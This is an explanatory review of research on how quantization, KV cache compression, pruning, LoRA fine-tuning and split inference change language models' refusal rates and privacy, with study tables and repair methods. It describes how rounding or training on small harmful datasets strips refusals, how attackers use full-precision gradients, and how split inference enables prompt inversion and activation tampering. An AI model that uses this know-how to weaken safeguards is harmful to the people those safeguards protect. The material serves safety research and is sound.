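# How compression, split inference and local fine-tuning affect the safety of language models

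## Safety training and the ways a model is changed for deployment

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Some developers, including Meta, Google and Alibaba, publish the numbers that make up their models, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. Before release, the developer usually trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and tests how well the training worked. These tests normally use the full-precision baseline, the version that stores each number in 16 bits. People often run a different version, which may have rounded numbers, parts removed or extra training, or may be split across several machines. The deployed model is the exact combination that users reach, including the number format and the machines. Safety results for the baseline may not hold for the deployed model, and some deployed models have privacy risks that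 the baseline did not.

### What safety training changes

The software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer multiplies it by large tables of numbers, and one part of the layer, called attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens. The numbers in the tables are the weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them. The vector that a layer produces for a token is an activation, which varies with the prompt. After the last layer, the software converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

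A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, which gives it no particular tendency to refuse requests. In safety training, developers then show the model acceptable answers or reward it for giving them, adjusting its weights until it is more likely to decline a harmful request than to fulfill it. The refusals come from the same weights that produce poems and code, not from a separate filter.

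Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, stress that a model can still predict ordinary text well while complying with requests it used to refuse. They also draw on earlier findings that refusal depends on a small number of directions in activation space, along which the harmful requests that a model refuses differ from harmless ones. If so, a small disturbance along those directions could affect refusals a great deal, while a larger one elsewhere might not affect them at all.

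### How researchers count refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that it fulfils under a stated test or attack, which may be nothing more than asking plainly. Both need a judge to label the answers: a person, another language model, or a simple search for phrases like "I cannot". Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual attack success rate as

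ASR = (number of requests with at least one successful answer in K tries) / (number of requests)

The number of tries, K, is easy to overlook. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, 90 tries raise the chance of at least one success to about 60%, even though the model is no less safe. The choice of judge can matter even more. In the same experiments, one category of attack scored 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% when a language model judged the answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that every answer a judge wrongly labels a success counts toward the success rate.

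Compressed models make this worse because some of them are broken. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 downloadable builds of code-writing models in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven could solve almost none of the programming tasks, yet they streamed text at normal speed without crashing or refusing. A phrase search would record such a build as complying with every harmful request, even though its answers would be useless. Xu and colleagues did the opposite and had their human annotators label garbled text as refusal. Their main labels came from a classifier, which agreed with the final human labels on 94% of 200 answers. Counting garbled text either way is defensible, but readers need to know which convention a paper used.

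Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are worth comparing only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. A before-and-after test of one model can meet the first condition fairly easily by keeping the requests, settings and judge the same, but comparisons across papers usually can't meet it. They also point to growing doubt about whether refusal is a good stand-in for safety. Most compression research uses refusal anyway because it is easy to measure.

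### The changes themselves

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits by rounding them to a coarser grid. The basic formula is

Q(x) = s · round((x − z)/s) + z

where x is the original number, s (the scale) is the distance between neighbouring grid points, and z shifts the grid. Take s = 0.2 and z = 0. Then 0.37 divided by 0.2 is 1.85, which rounds to 2, and 2 times 0.2 is 0.4. The stored value is off by 0.03, and no value within the grid's range can be off by more than half the scale, here 0.1.

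The number of bits limits how fine the grid can be. With b bits there are 2^b grid points, so *AsymKV* (2024) sets the scale to the range of the values divided by 2^b − 1. Four bits give 16 points, and a scale of 0.2 covers a span of 3.0. Two bits give four points, and covering the same width needs a scale of 1.0, at which 0.37 becomes 0. A single large value does similar damage. If one number in a group stretches the range to 30, the 4-bit scale for the whole group rises to 2, and every small number in it rounds to zero. (Notation varies. In *OneComp* (2026) and many other papers z is a whole number added after the division, so their formulas look different, and real quantizers also clip values that fall off the end of the grid.)

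People compress models largely to save memory. Seven billion weights take 14 gigabytes at 16 bits, which requires a large graphics card, but only about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes memory as one of the main limits that push people to compress models for phones, workstations and company servers.

GPTQ and AWQ are two widely used methods for choosing the rounding. Both run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find which rounding errors matter most. The program llama.cpp, which reads a third family of formats stored in GGUF files, can optionally do the same. Calibration can determine whether the model works at all. Patodiya rebuilt a broken 3-billion-parameter coding model with the same weights, tools and mix of number formats, adding only calibration. At three compression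 levels, the original solved none of 164 tasks, while the rebuilt model solved between 76 and 113.

KV cache compression leaves the model's weights unchanged. To generate each new token, the attention calculation in each layer uses a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token. The software stores these vectors in a cache to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation, the cache can take up more memory than anything else, so operators shrink it by rounding the vectors or discarding some of them. Rounding introduces a small error into the attention calculation at every step. A deployed model can therefore behave differently from the one the developer tested, even when the weights are identical.

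Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers that seem unimportant. According to Huang and colleagues, the usual methods remove the weights closest to zero or those that contribute least to predicting ordinary text. Distillation trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher. The student has its own weights, so it learns the teacher's refusals only to the extent that it is trained to imitate them.

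A LoRA adapter is a way to train a model further with less computation. The owner keeps the original weight table W fixed and trains two thin tables, A and B. The software adds their product to W, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. People share these small adapter files separately from the model they modify.

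Split inference divides a model's layers between machines. A phone might run the first few and send the resulting activations to a server that runs the rest. This lets a device use a model too large for its memory, and it seems to keep the user's words on the device, since only lists of numbers cross the network.

### Who runs changed models

Many people run language models locally, though nobody has a good count. Patodiya writes that running a model locally now usually means downloading a quantized file, and cites an internet-wide scan that found more than 320,000 self-hosted language model services open to the public, a count that excludes services behind a firewall. Registry staff or volunteers make the quantized files, and neither the registry pages nor the file metadata that Patodiya examined recorded even a test that the file works.

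Unaffiliated developers' share of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. According to Hugging Face (2026), individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute models now steer much of what typical users can run. The company counted more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family in March 2026 and 151,448 in its summer report (quoted by Constellation Research), with roughly 200 more added each day.

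*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), however, attributes only 4% of downloads to quantized models, against 21% to fine-tuned ones. The 4% figure probably understates the use of compressed models, because many people download the full weights and quantize them while loading, and others get models from Ollama's separate library. *The ATOM Report* (2026) adds that one download can represent a large private deployment, while automated systems inflate the totals for small models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* also attributes 7% of downloads to models modified two or more times, so the copy someone runs may be several steps removed from anything the original developer tested.

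### What can go wrong

The main worry with quantization, cache compression, pruning, distillation and fine-tuning is that the deployed model may answer harmful requests that the baseline refused, or start refusing harmless ones.

In split inference, the second machine receives activations that can contain enough information to reconstruct the user's prompt. This reconstruction is called prompt inversion, and it can happen even if the model refuses every harmful request. Similarly, the weights of a locally fine-tuned adapter can reveal whether a particular record was in the training data.

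A compromised machine in the chain could also change the model's answer by modifying the activations before passing them on, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*. Checking the weight files would not catch this, because the weights would be unchanged.

Tampering is any change to a model's weights or activations that weakens its safeguards, whether or not anyone meant it to. It can be accidental, as when a hobbyist rounds a model's weights to fit it on a laptop and some refusals disappear, or deliberate, when someone wants the safeguards gone. Kadadekar (2026) distinguishes the two in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, citing earlier work in which quantization activated harmful behaviour that the full-precision model had suppressed. Someone who downloads such a model may not intend to weaken its safeguards.

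An evaluator can test for accidental erosion by averaging results over a sample of ordinary requests. That is not enough against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and chooses or tunes the attack to beat it. Huang and colleagues give an example of a defence that only appears to work. Many attacks rely on gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Rounding makes a quantized model's gradients nearly useless, so the model can look robust. But an attacker with access to the full-precision original can use its gradients instead, which removes the apparent protection.

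### The security drift argument

In October 2026, Li and colleagues named the general problem security drift. Let f be the original model and f′ the changed one. Let L be the task loss, meaning the average error on ordinary work such as predicting text, and let S be some security property, such as resistance to attacks or how much an observer can learn about the prompt. People who compress models check that L(f) ≈ L(f′), but Li and colleagues argue that this does not imply S(f) ≈ S(f′).

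A model's average score can barely change even if its answers to a few items do. Suppose a test has 10,000 items and 20 of them are harmful requests. A model could reverse its answer on all 20 and move the overall score by only 0.2 percentage points. Split inference is the clearest case of a safety change that task loss does not measure. If the machines pass the activations along exactly, the output and task loss stay the same, but a second party can now see something about the prompt.

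*UniComp* (2026) compared 17 combinations of model and compression method and found almost no rank correlation between safety and retained performance (−0.04), although truthfulness, robustness and ethics scores correlated strongly with performance (0.73 to 0.90). Seventeen cases are too few to rule out a moderate link between safety and performance in either direction, but the result gives no support for inferring safety from performance. Kadadekar also reports individual quantized models that kept their text quality while their refusal rates fell by 12 percentage points or more.

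Li and colleagues also say that the change can go either way. Their drift formula uses the absolute difference, so it doesn't show the direction of the change; a signed difference would be more useful. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes made models more likely to refuse. The evidence that safety really improves is weaker than the evidence that it changes. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), safe answers from Gemma-7B rose from 92.9% to 93.7% after AWQ quantization, less than the reported standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.3% to 78.7% under GPTQ, somewhat more than its standard deviation of about 3.3 points.

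Li and colleagues also tested six small models with 100 harmful requests each. Their results were mixed, though they concluded that compression systematically degrades safeguards. At 4 bits, 80 of the 600 outcomes changed, and 34 of those went from refusal to compliance. If both figures are shares of the same requests, as the whole-number percentages suggest, the other 46 went from compliance to refusal, so the 4-bit models refused slightly more often overall. However, the detector counted any answer containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so some of those 46 may have been helpful answers with a warning attached.

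## What weight quantization does to refusals

Rounding a model's weights can leave its refusals almost untouched or remove most of them, and the number of bits is a poor predictor of which. Two 4-bit versions of the same model can have refusal rates that differ by tens of percentage points because they were quantized with different methods.

### How each method chooses the rounded weights

The GGUF formats are the simplest. In names such as Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, the digit gives the approximate number of bits per weight and the letters mark variants. The software divides each weight table into small blocks and gives each block its own scale, chosen to keep the rounded weights close to the originals. An unusually large value therefore reduces precision only within its own block. Some variants also keep the more sensitive tables at higher precision, so not every weight in a "4-bit" model is stored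 in 4 bits.

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, proposed a method that judges rounded weights by their effect on a layer's output. For a layer with weights W and calibration inputs X, the goal, as Bhatele puts it in lecture slides for a University of Maryland course, is the rounded table Ŵ with the smallest squared error:

‖WX − ŴX‖²

GPTQ works through the weights in order. After rounding some, it adjusts the rest to cancel as much of the error as it can. Suppose two weights are both 0.28, the grid spacing is 0.2, and their inputs are always equal on the calibration text. When both inputs are 1, the correct output is 0.56. Rounding each weight to the nearest grid point gives 0.2 and 0.2, for an output of 0.4 and an error of 0.16. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.2, raises the second by the missing 0.08 to 0.36, and rounds that to 0.4. The output is then 0.6, with an error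 of 0.04.

This correction depends on the calibration text. If a different prompt produces inputs of 1 and −1, the original layer and the plainly rounded one both output 0, but the GPTQ version outputs −0.2. A model calibrated on web pages might not receive inputs like these until someone asks it for something dangerous.

AWQ starts from the observation that about 1% of the weights matter far more than the rest, because large activations multiply them. It uses sample text to find those weights, scales them up before rounding, and scales the matching inputs down by the same factor. For example, rounding a weight of 0.28 to 0.2 gives an error of 0.08. Doubling it first gives 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. Halving the input then has the same effect as using a weight of 0.3, so the error is only 0.02.

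GPTQ and AWQ both compress a finished model. Quantization-aware training keeps adjusting the model with the rounding in place. The software computes answers with rounded weights, measures the loss on training text, and changes the underlying weights to reduce it. This takes more computation, but the model can adapt to the rounding.

None of these procedures checks whether the model still refuses anything. The squared error gives no extra weight to the few directions on which refusals seem to depend. It is also summed over calibration text that may contain no harmful requests. A refusal can also depend on a single word. If a model gives "I" a 52% probability as the first word of its answer and "Sure" 48%, a small error can reverse the order and change the rest of the answer while barely affecting the total error. Quantization won't necessarily make refusals worse, but the objective does little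 to protect them.

### Early results

The first broad study found little loss of trustworthiness at moderate precision. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three 13-billion-parameter models and scored them in eight areas, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics. At 8 bits, no score fell by as much as 3 points on a 100-point scale. At 4 bits, none of Llama 2 Chat's scores fell by more than 5 points, and its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ.

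These gains partly reflect changes in how often the models refused. In the ethics tasks, a model has to recognise immoral actions, and the 4-bit model answered many questions that the original had declined. Fewer refusals can improve results on such a test but worsen them on a test of dangerous requests. Fairness improved at 8 bits for the opposite reason. The model refused more than half of the questions, and did so evenly across the groups. Moderate quantization can therefore preserve trustworthiness, but this finding is weaker evidence about refusals than it appears to be.

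At 3 bits, the GPTQ model lost about 50 points on toxicity but only about 8 on a general knowledge test. AWQ's worst loss at 3 bits was about 10 points. The GPTQ model responded to 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10–60% for the more precise versions, despite instructions to avoid toxic content. Hong and colleagues suspected that it had lost the ability to follow instructions in general. A separate test was consistent with this explanation, since the 3-bit GPTQ model was very bad at following ordinary instructions, while the AWQ model was much better.

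They also repeated the 3-bit and 4-bit experiments with three random samples of calibration text. GPTQ's scores varied by more than 5 points in three areas at 4 bits, and by as much as 15 points at 3 bits. Two people could therefore run the same program on the same model and get noticeably different results, and neither could tell this from the general knowledge score.

### Fifty-one versions of six models

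In June 2026, Kadadekar tested whether checking a compressed model's quality makes separate safety tests unnecessary. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. It included up to seven GGUF formats of each model, plus five 4-bit AWQ versions and six 4-bit GPTQ versions. Each version received 468 safety prompts and 735 quality prompts, which included summaries, questions and programming tasks.

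Kadadekar called a version a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while its quality score rose or fell by no more than 2 points. For a near miss, the quality score could fall by up to 5 points. Kadadekar compared each version with the 16-bit model where one was available, and otherwise with the most precise version in the set. Nine versions were hidden dangers and one was a near miss. The quality column shows BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

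| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.2-1b | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| llama3.2-1b | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| llama3.2-3b | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| llama3.2-3b | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| mistral-7b | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| llama3.2-1b | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| mistral-7b | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
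| qwen2.5-7b | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| mistral-7b (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions are in the table. Two more, both made from qwen2.5-1.5b, lost quality as well as safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. Only the two made from qwen2.5-7b kept both.

If each version was tested on 220 prompts, which would fit the percentages, the GPTQ version of llama3.2-1b refused about 150 fewer than the original. The Q5_K_M, Q6_K and Q8_0 formats changed every model's refusal rate by less than 3 points. A language model judged the answers for the second result but not the first. When the same judge labels all the answers, the gap is nearly as wide, with changes of up to 51 points for GPTQ and 57 for AWQ. Q4_K_M, also nominally a 4-bit format, changed refusal rates by at most 2.7 points on that count, although one of its six versions failed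 Kadadekar's overall check.

The main judge was Google's open model gemma3:12b. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with it on 89.9% overall, 91.1% in the refusal test and 73.8% in the truthfulness test. Kadadekar reports that the second judge changed none of the ten classifications. The table's Q3_K_S entry still looks doubtful, because on the first judge's labels no Q3_K_S version changed by more than 8.2 points, which is below the threshold. The largest AWQ and GPTQ losses are far too big for disagreement between the judges to matter.

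Kadadekar also correlated quality measures with safety measures within each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost every pairing would split this way if quality and safety were unrelated (the chance of six models all showing the same sign would be 1 in 32). Still, quality could substitute for safety testing only if the two were strongly and consistently linked, and the data show no sign of that.

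Llama3.2-1b's quality score rose by more than 8 points after compression. A model is unlikely to get that much better by losing three quarters of its bits, so the score may reflect a change in style or length. The software is also a possible confound. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in llama.cpp, used separate programs for AWQ and GPTQ, and combined earlier GGUF tests with newer runs. If those programs format prompts differently, that could change how often a model refuses and how closely its answers match the references. Someone who runs the AWQ version gets the lower refusal rate either way, but rounding may not be the only cause.

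The study covers no model above 7 billion parameters. No human judged the answers, and two language models can make the same mistakes, for instance on answers that wrap harmful content in disclaimers. The prompts were single questions in English. The results are most useful for the small models that people run on their own machines, and much less useful for a 70-billion-parameter model on a company server.

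### A screening index

Testing every version takes time, so Kadadekar built an index to pick out the ones that most need it. The Refusal Template Stability Index measures changes in the wording of refusals. A safety-trained model tends to open its refusals with the same few phrases, and the versions that lost refusals also tended to lose that habit. The index is a weighted sum:

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

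Each φ is the size of the change in one feature, rescaled from 0 to 1. The features are the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the proportion of distinct openings, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length of a refusal. The weights reflect how closely each feature tracked lost refusals in the same study. The GPTQ version of llama3.2-1b scored 0.43, which counts as high risk. The share of its refusals that used the most common opening had fallen by 33.5 points, and its average refusal had grown by 68 tokens.

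With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all ten versions in the table for further testing and placed 23 of the 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group. The proportion of distinct openings alone identified nine of the ten. The index still flagged all ten when Kadadekar recalculated the weights without the version being scored. That is a fairly lenient test, since other versions of the same model stayed in the data and the features and cutoff stayed the same. Even taken at face value, ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

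A much simpler rule does almost as well on these data. Testing every AWQ and GPTQ version, along with every GGUF file at 3 bits or below, would also have caught all ten and left 22 versions in the low-risk group instead of 23. Both the rule and the index benefit from hindsight, but the rule requires only the name of the format. The index requires the model's answers to harmful requests, and someone who has those could count the refusals directly. The index might be useful for finding an unusually bad Q4_K_M file or an unusually good GPTQ one, but showing that would take a new set of models. Kadadekar says that anyone using the index elsewhere should recalibrate it first.

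### Calibration and training data

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of using unsafe data during quantization, then proposed a repair. They tested four quantization methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. AWQ involves no further training. AQLM, which stores groups of weights as combinations of entries from a learned codebook, added some fine-tuning. LLM-QAT applies quantization-aware training to all the weights, and QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantized model.

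For the three methods with training, they used sets of ten examples. One set was ordinary, another encouraged compliance without being openly harmful, and the last was openly harmful. Before quantization, the attack success rate was 0.3% for Llama 2 and 9.2% for Gemma. These are the rates at 4 bits:

| Model | Method | Ordinary examples | Examples encouraging compliance | Openly harmful examples |
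|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| Llama 2 | LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| Llama 2 | QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Gemma | AQLM | 25.3% | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemma | LLM-QAT | 20.7% | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| Gemma | QLoRA | 39.4% | 68.6% | 61.3% |

Even ordinary examples weakened both models' refusals, and the bad sets removed most of them. For Gemma, the examples that only encouraged compliance did more damage than the openly harmful ones under every method, so scanning the data for harmful content would not be enough. General usefulness hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality scored out of ten, Llama 2 scored 6.65 before quantization and between 6.40 and 6.71 after these three methods.

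This is probably due more to training than to rounding. With ordinary examples at 8 bits, the Llama 2 rates were 17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7%, almost the same as at 4 bits, although an 8-bit grid is about 17 times finer. A full-precision model trained on the same examples would separate the two effects, but the main comparison doesn't include one. Either way, quantizing a model with one of these methods can also mean retraining it on data that its users may never see.

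Chen and colleagues treated AWQ as a method without calibration data, so they tested it by varying how randomly the software picks each token. More random choices raise the attack success rate even without compression, so the 0.3% figure is the wrong baseline for AWQ. Llama 2's attack success rate rose from 29.8% at full precision to 37.1% with 4-bit AWQ under one sampling setting, and from 25.1% to 42.4% under another. (Their text pairs 29.8% with 42.4%, which mixes the two settings.) Averaged across all six settings, the rate rose from 24.6% to 36.4% for Llama 2 and from 9.7% to 15.9% for Gemma.

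In a fair comparison, AWQ weakened refusals by about 12 points for Llama 2 and 6 for Gemma. But the 8-bit versions averaged 34.6% and 15.8%, so most of the loss had already happened at a precision where rounding errors are tiny. This is hard to reconcile with the negligible 8-bit losses that Hong and colleagues found in a larger Llama 2 model, or with Kadadekar's small changes at Q8_0. The different tests may explain some of the discrepancy, since random sampling gives a weakened model more chances to fail to refuse. Hong and colleagues calibrated AWQ on 128 text samples, the same number as for GPTQ, so the effect of unsafe calibration text on AWQ remains an open question here.

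Chen and colleagues also measured Llama 2 at lower precision, using ordinary examples:

| Precision | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 bits | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 bits | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 bits | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

The AWQ figures are lower than before, presumably because the models used their default sampling. Here the number of bits clearly matters, but mostly below 4. The authors write that the damage rises most steeply between 4 and 3 bits and then begins to level off. This matches their results for QLoRA and AWQ, but for AQLM and LLM-QAT the damage rose more between 3 and 2 bits.

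### Why some versions fail

Kadadekar tested whether rounding does extra damage to the parts of the model that produce refusals. To find these parts, he compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts and selected the 5% of neurons in each examined layer that differed most. In the AWQ and GPTQ versions, these neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, a difference far too large to be chance. But the ratio was about the same in the versions that kept their refusals as in those that lost them (p = 0.98), so the extra error may contribute to the problem but can't explain why only some versions lost their refusals. It may not be specific to safety either, since neurons that respond strongly to anything could have larger errors.

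Quantization does not seem to rotate the refusal direction enough to stop later layers from responding to it. Kadadekar compared the direction before and after quantization using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine stayed above 0.97 in every version, an angle of less than about 14 degrees, and did not distinguish the dangerous versions from the rest. The test included only 11 quantized versions, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. The cosine also does not measure how far a harmful request pushes the activation in the refusal direction. That push might have become too small to trigger a refusal, but Kadadekar leaves measuring it to future work. Changes in the model's confidence, or in its uncertainty about the first word of an answer, did not identify the failures either.

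The instruction-following explanation fits the 3-bit GPTQ model better than it fits quantization in general. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that refusals, resistance to deceptive prompts and instruction-following degraded independently at 8 and 4 bits. A model can evidently lose some refusals while still following instructions well. This is more dangerous than when both degrade, because the model's harmful answers are more likely to be useful.

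Low precision alone is not enough to cause the failures. In *Silent Alarm*, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 6.7% of 313 dangerous prompts at 16 bits and 5.4% at 4 bits. Qwen3-1.7B went from 20.4% to 18.8%, and Gemma 2 9B stayed at 2.2%. The study used a rounding scheme without calibration text, so its results are consistent with calibration causing some of the harm, but its models and tests also differ from Kadadekar's. A cleaner experiment would quantize one model to 4 bits, run every version in the same software, and vary only the rounding method and the calibration text.

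*Silent Alarm* also measured whether a model internally recognises danger before it starts to answer. The score is the probability that a dangerous prompt makes danger-related words more prominent in the model's internal state than a harmless prompt does. For Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 0.895 to 0.854 at 4 bits, even though harmful answers became slightly rarer. A similar measure suggested that several models had become more inclined to comply with dangerous prompts, which the authors call the main vulnerability of quantized models. Their behavioural results don't support this claim, since harmful answers did not become more common at 4 bits in any of the six models they tested. The internal shift could predict failures that a harder test would expose, or it could have no effect on what users see.

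## Quantization methods that preserve or restore safety

Researchers have developed several methods to keep or restore a quantized model's refusals. Q-resafe retrains the model after rounding, Contrastive Alignment Quantization changes what the quantizer minimises, and Q-realign uses the rounding step to undo damage from earlier fine-tuning. Each improved the safety scores its developers measured, but some of those scores are weak measures of refusal.

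### Repairing a model after quantization

Q-resafe, the repair that Chen and colleagues proposed, needs the original model, the quantized model and a set of prompts. Both models answer each prompt. The software marks the original's answer as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected, so nobody has to write or grade anything. If the original isn't available, another well-aligned model can supply the preferred answers. The repair then uses direct preference optimization, an existing training method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely:

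L = −average of log σ( β log[p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)] )

In this formula, x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. p₀ is the probability the quantized model gave an answer before the repair, p is the probability it gives that answer now, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.01, which lets the model move much further from its starting point before the loss levels off.

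The repair adds a rounded, partly masked LoRA update to the quantized weights Q₀:

Q = Q₀ + Quant(M ⊙ BA)

The mask M is a table of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so a zero leaves the corresponding weight unchanged. To choose which weights to update, the software multiplies each weight by its gradient on the calibration text. The size of the result estimates how much the model's predictions depend on that weight. The weights with the largest results get ones, and the software recomputes the mask every 1,000 steps. The output is a patched model in the same low-precision format.

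Chen and colleagues describe this as fixing a small, safety-critical portion of the weights, but the default mask covers 60% of them. The adapter may not be small either. They give its rank as 2,048 in the main text but 128 in an appendix. At rank 2,048, the adapter's two matrices for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer contain as many numbers as the layer itself.

Attack success rates at 4 bits fell substantially. The middle column shows the range across AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA. The original rates were 0.3% for Llama 2 and 9.2% for Gemma.

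| Model | Data set | Without repair | With Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Ordinary examples | 16.9–42.3% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 | 10 examples encouraging compliance | 75.5–83.4% | 13.6% |
| Llama 2 | 100 openly harmful examples | 81.9–95.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemma | Ordinary examples | 20.7–39.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemma | 10 examples encouraging compliance | 68.4–69.9% | 14.7% |
| Gemma | 100 openly harmful examples | 66.0–75.9% | 11.0% |

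The repair brings both models close to their original safety when the data is ordinary, but with harmful data Llama 2 still fulfils about 14% of harmful requests. The comparison also favours Q-resafe because it uses only the prompts from each dataset and takes its preferred answers from the original model, while the other methods learn from the harmful answers. This helps someone who doesn't trust their calibration data, but it doesn't show that the method can withstand training on harmful answers.

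Full-precision Llama 2 also reached an attack success rate of 80.3% after fine-tuning on the same 100 harmful examples, so fine-tuning caused most of the damage in that test. Tests of three formats from bitsandbytes, a popular quantization library, better isolate the damage from rounding. Q-resafe cut the attack success rate from 19.2% to 5.2% for the 8-bit format LLM.int8(), from 23.9% to 5.5% for the 4-bit NF4, and from 35.2% to 6.0% for the 4-bit FP4.

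Updating fewer weights made Llama 2 both less safe and less useful, although the mask is meant to preserve usefulness by leaving most weights alone. When Chen and colleagues updated every weight, the model had an attack success rate of 1.6% and scored 7.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Updating 60% gave 1.8% and 7.1, and updating 20% gave 13.9% and 6.6. At its default setting, the mask did cut the time needed from 2.1 GPU-hours to 1.2. Ordinary preference training was just as effective as Q-resafe on models quantized with LLM-QAT (1.5% against 1.6%) and QLoRA (2.4% for both), though it took three to eight times as long. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the preference data and the loss.

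It is also unclear whether the mask finds weights specific to safety. Its score measures importance to whatever text the software uses, and ordinary conversations contain few refusals. A random mask of the same size would be a useful comparison. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* made a similar comparison for pruning.

That 2026 paper reports that removing 30 supposedly safety-critical components from a heavily pruned model left a genuine refusal rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.6% when random components were removed. This gives reason to doubt that refusals depend on a small set of parts that a mask can isolate, although the experiment removed whole components from a vision-language model rather than individual weights from a text model.

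### Keeping selected weights at full precision

AWQ involves no training, so Chen and colleagues also tried a training-free version of Q-resafe. It finds the high-scoring weights, leaves them at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. The average attack success rate over six sampling settings was 25.0% for Llama 2, compared with 36.4% under AWQ, and 10.3% for Gemma, compared with 15.9%. Both averages were less than a percentage point above those of the full-precision models.

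*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* refines the choice of weights. Its safety score subtracts a weight's importance to general tasks from its importance to safety:

score = I_safe − β · I_general

Each I is an average squared gradient. The safety term is computed on harmful requests and the general-task term on ordinary instructions. When β = 1, a weight that matters equally to both scores about zero. The method adds a similar score for fairness and keeps the highest-scoring 60% of weights at 16 bits.

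Leaving 60% of the weights uncompressed at 16 bits and storing the other 40% at 4 bits gives an average of 11.2 bits per weight, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 11.2 gigabytes. An 8-bit version needs only 8 gigabytes, and in the same study, the two 8-bit methods that adjust their scales while the model runs stayed close to the original on most English safety tests. Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits, which takes less memory than the 8-bit version.

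The same study compared its scoring with a reimplementation of Q-resafe's on Llama-3.1-8B. With 20% of weights protected, Q-resafe's scoring led to a lower attack success rate on one set of harmful requests (3.4% against 4.8%) and a higher rate on another (9.3% against 6.7%). With plain AWQ, the rates were 6.0% and 9.0%, both slightly lower than at full precision, so there was little damage to repair.

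Some gains are too large for weight protection to explain easily. The share of safe answers to harmful requests in Korean rose from 15.2% at full precision to 66.1% with 60% of weights kept unchanged and the rest rounded. Protecting weights should at best restore the model's original behaviour. The rounding may have happened to push this model towards refusal, but it could just as easily push another model away from it.

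### Changing what the quantizer minimises

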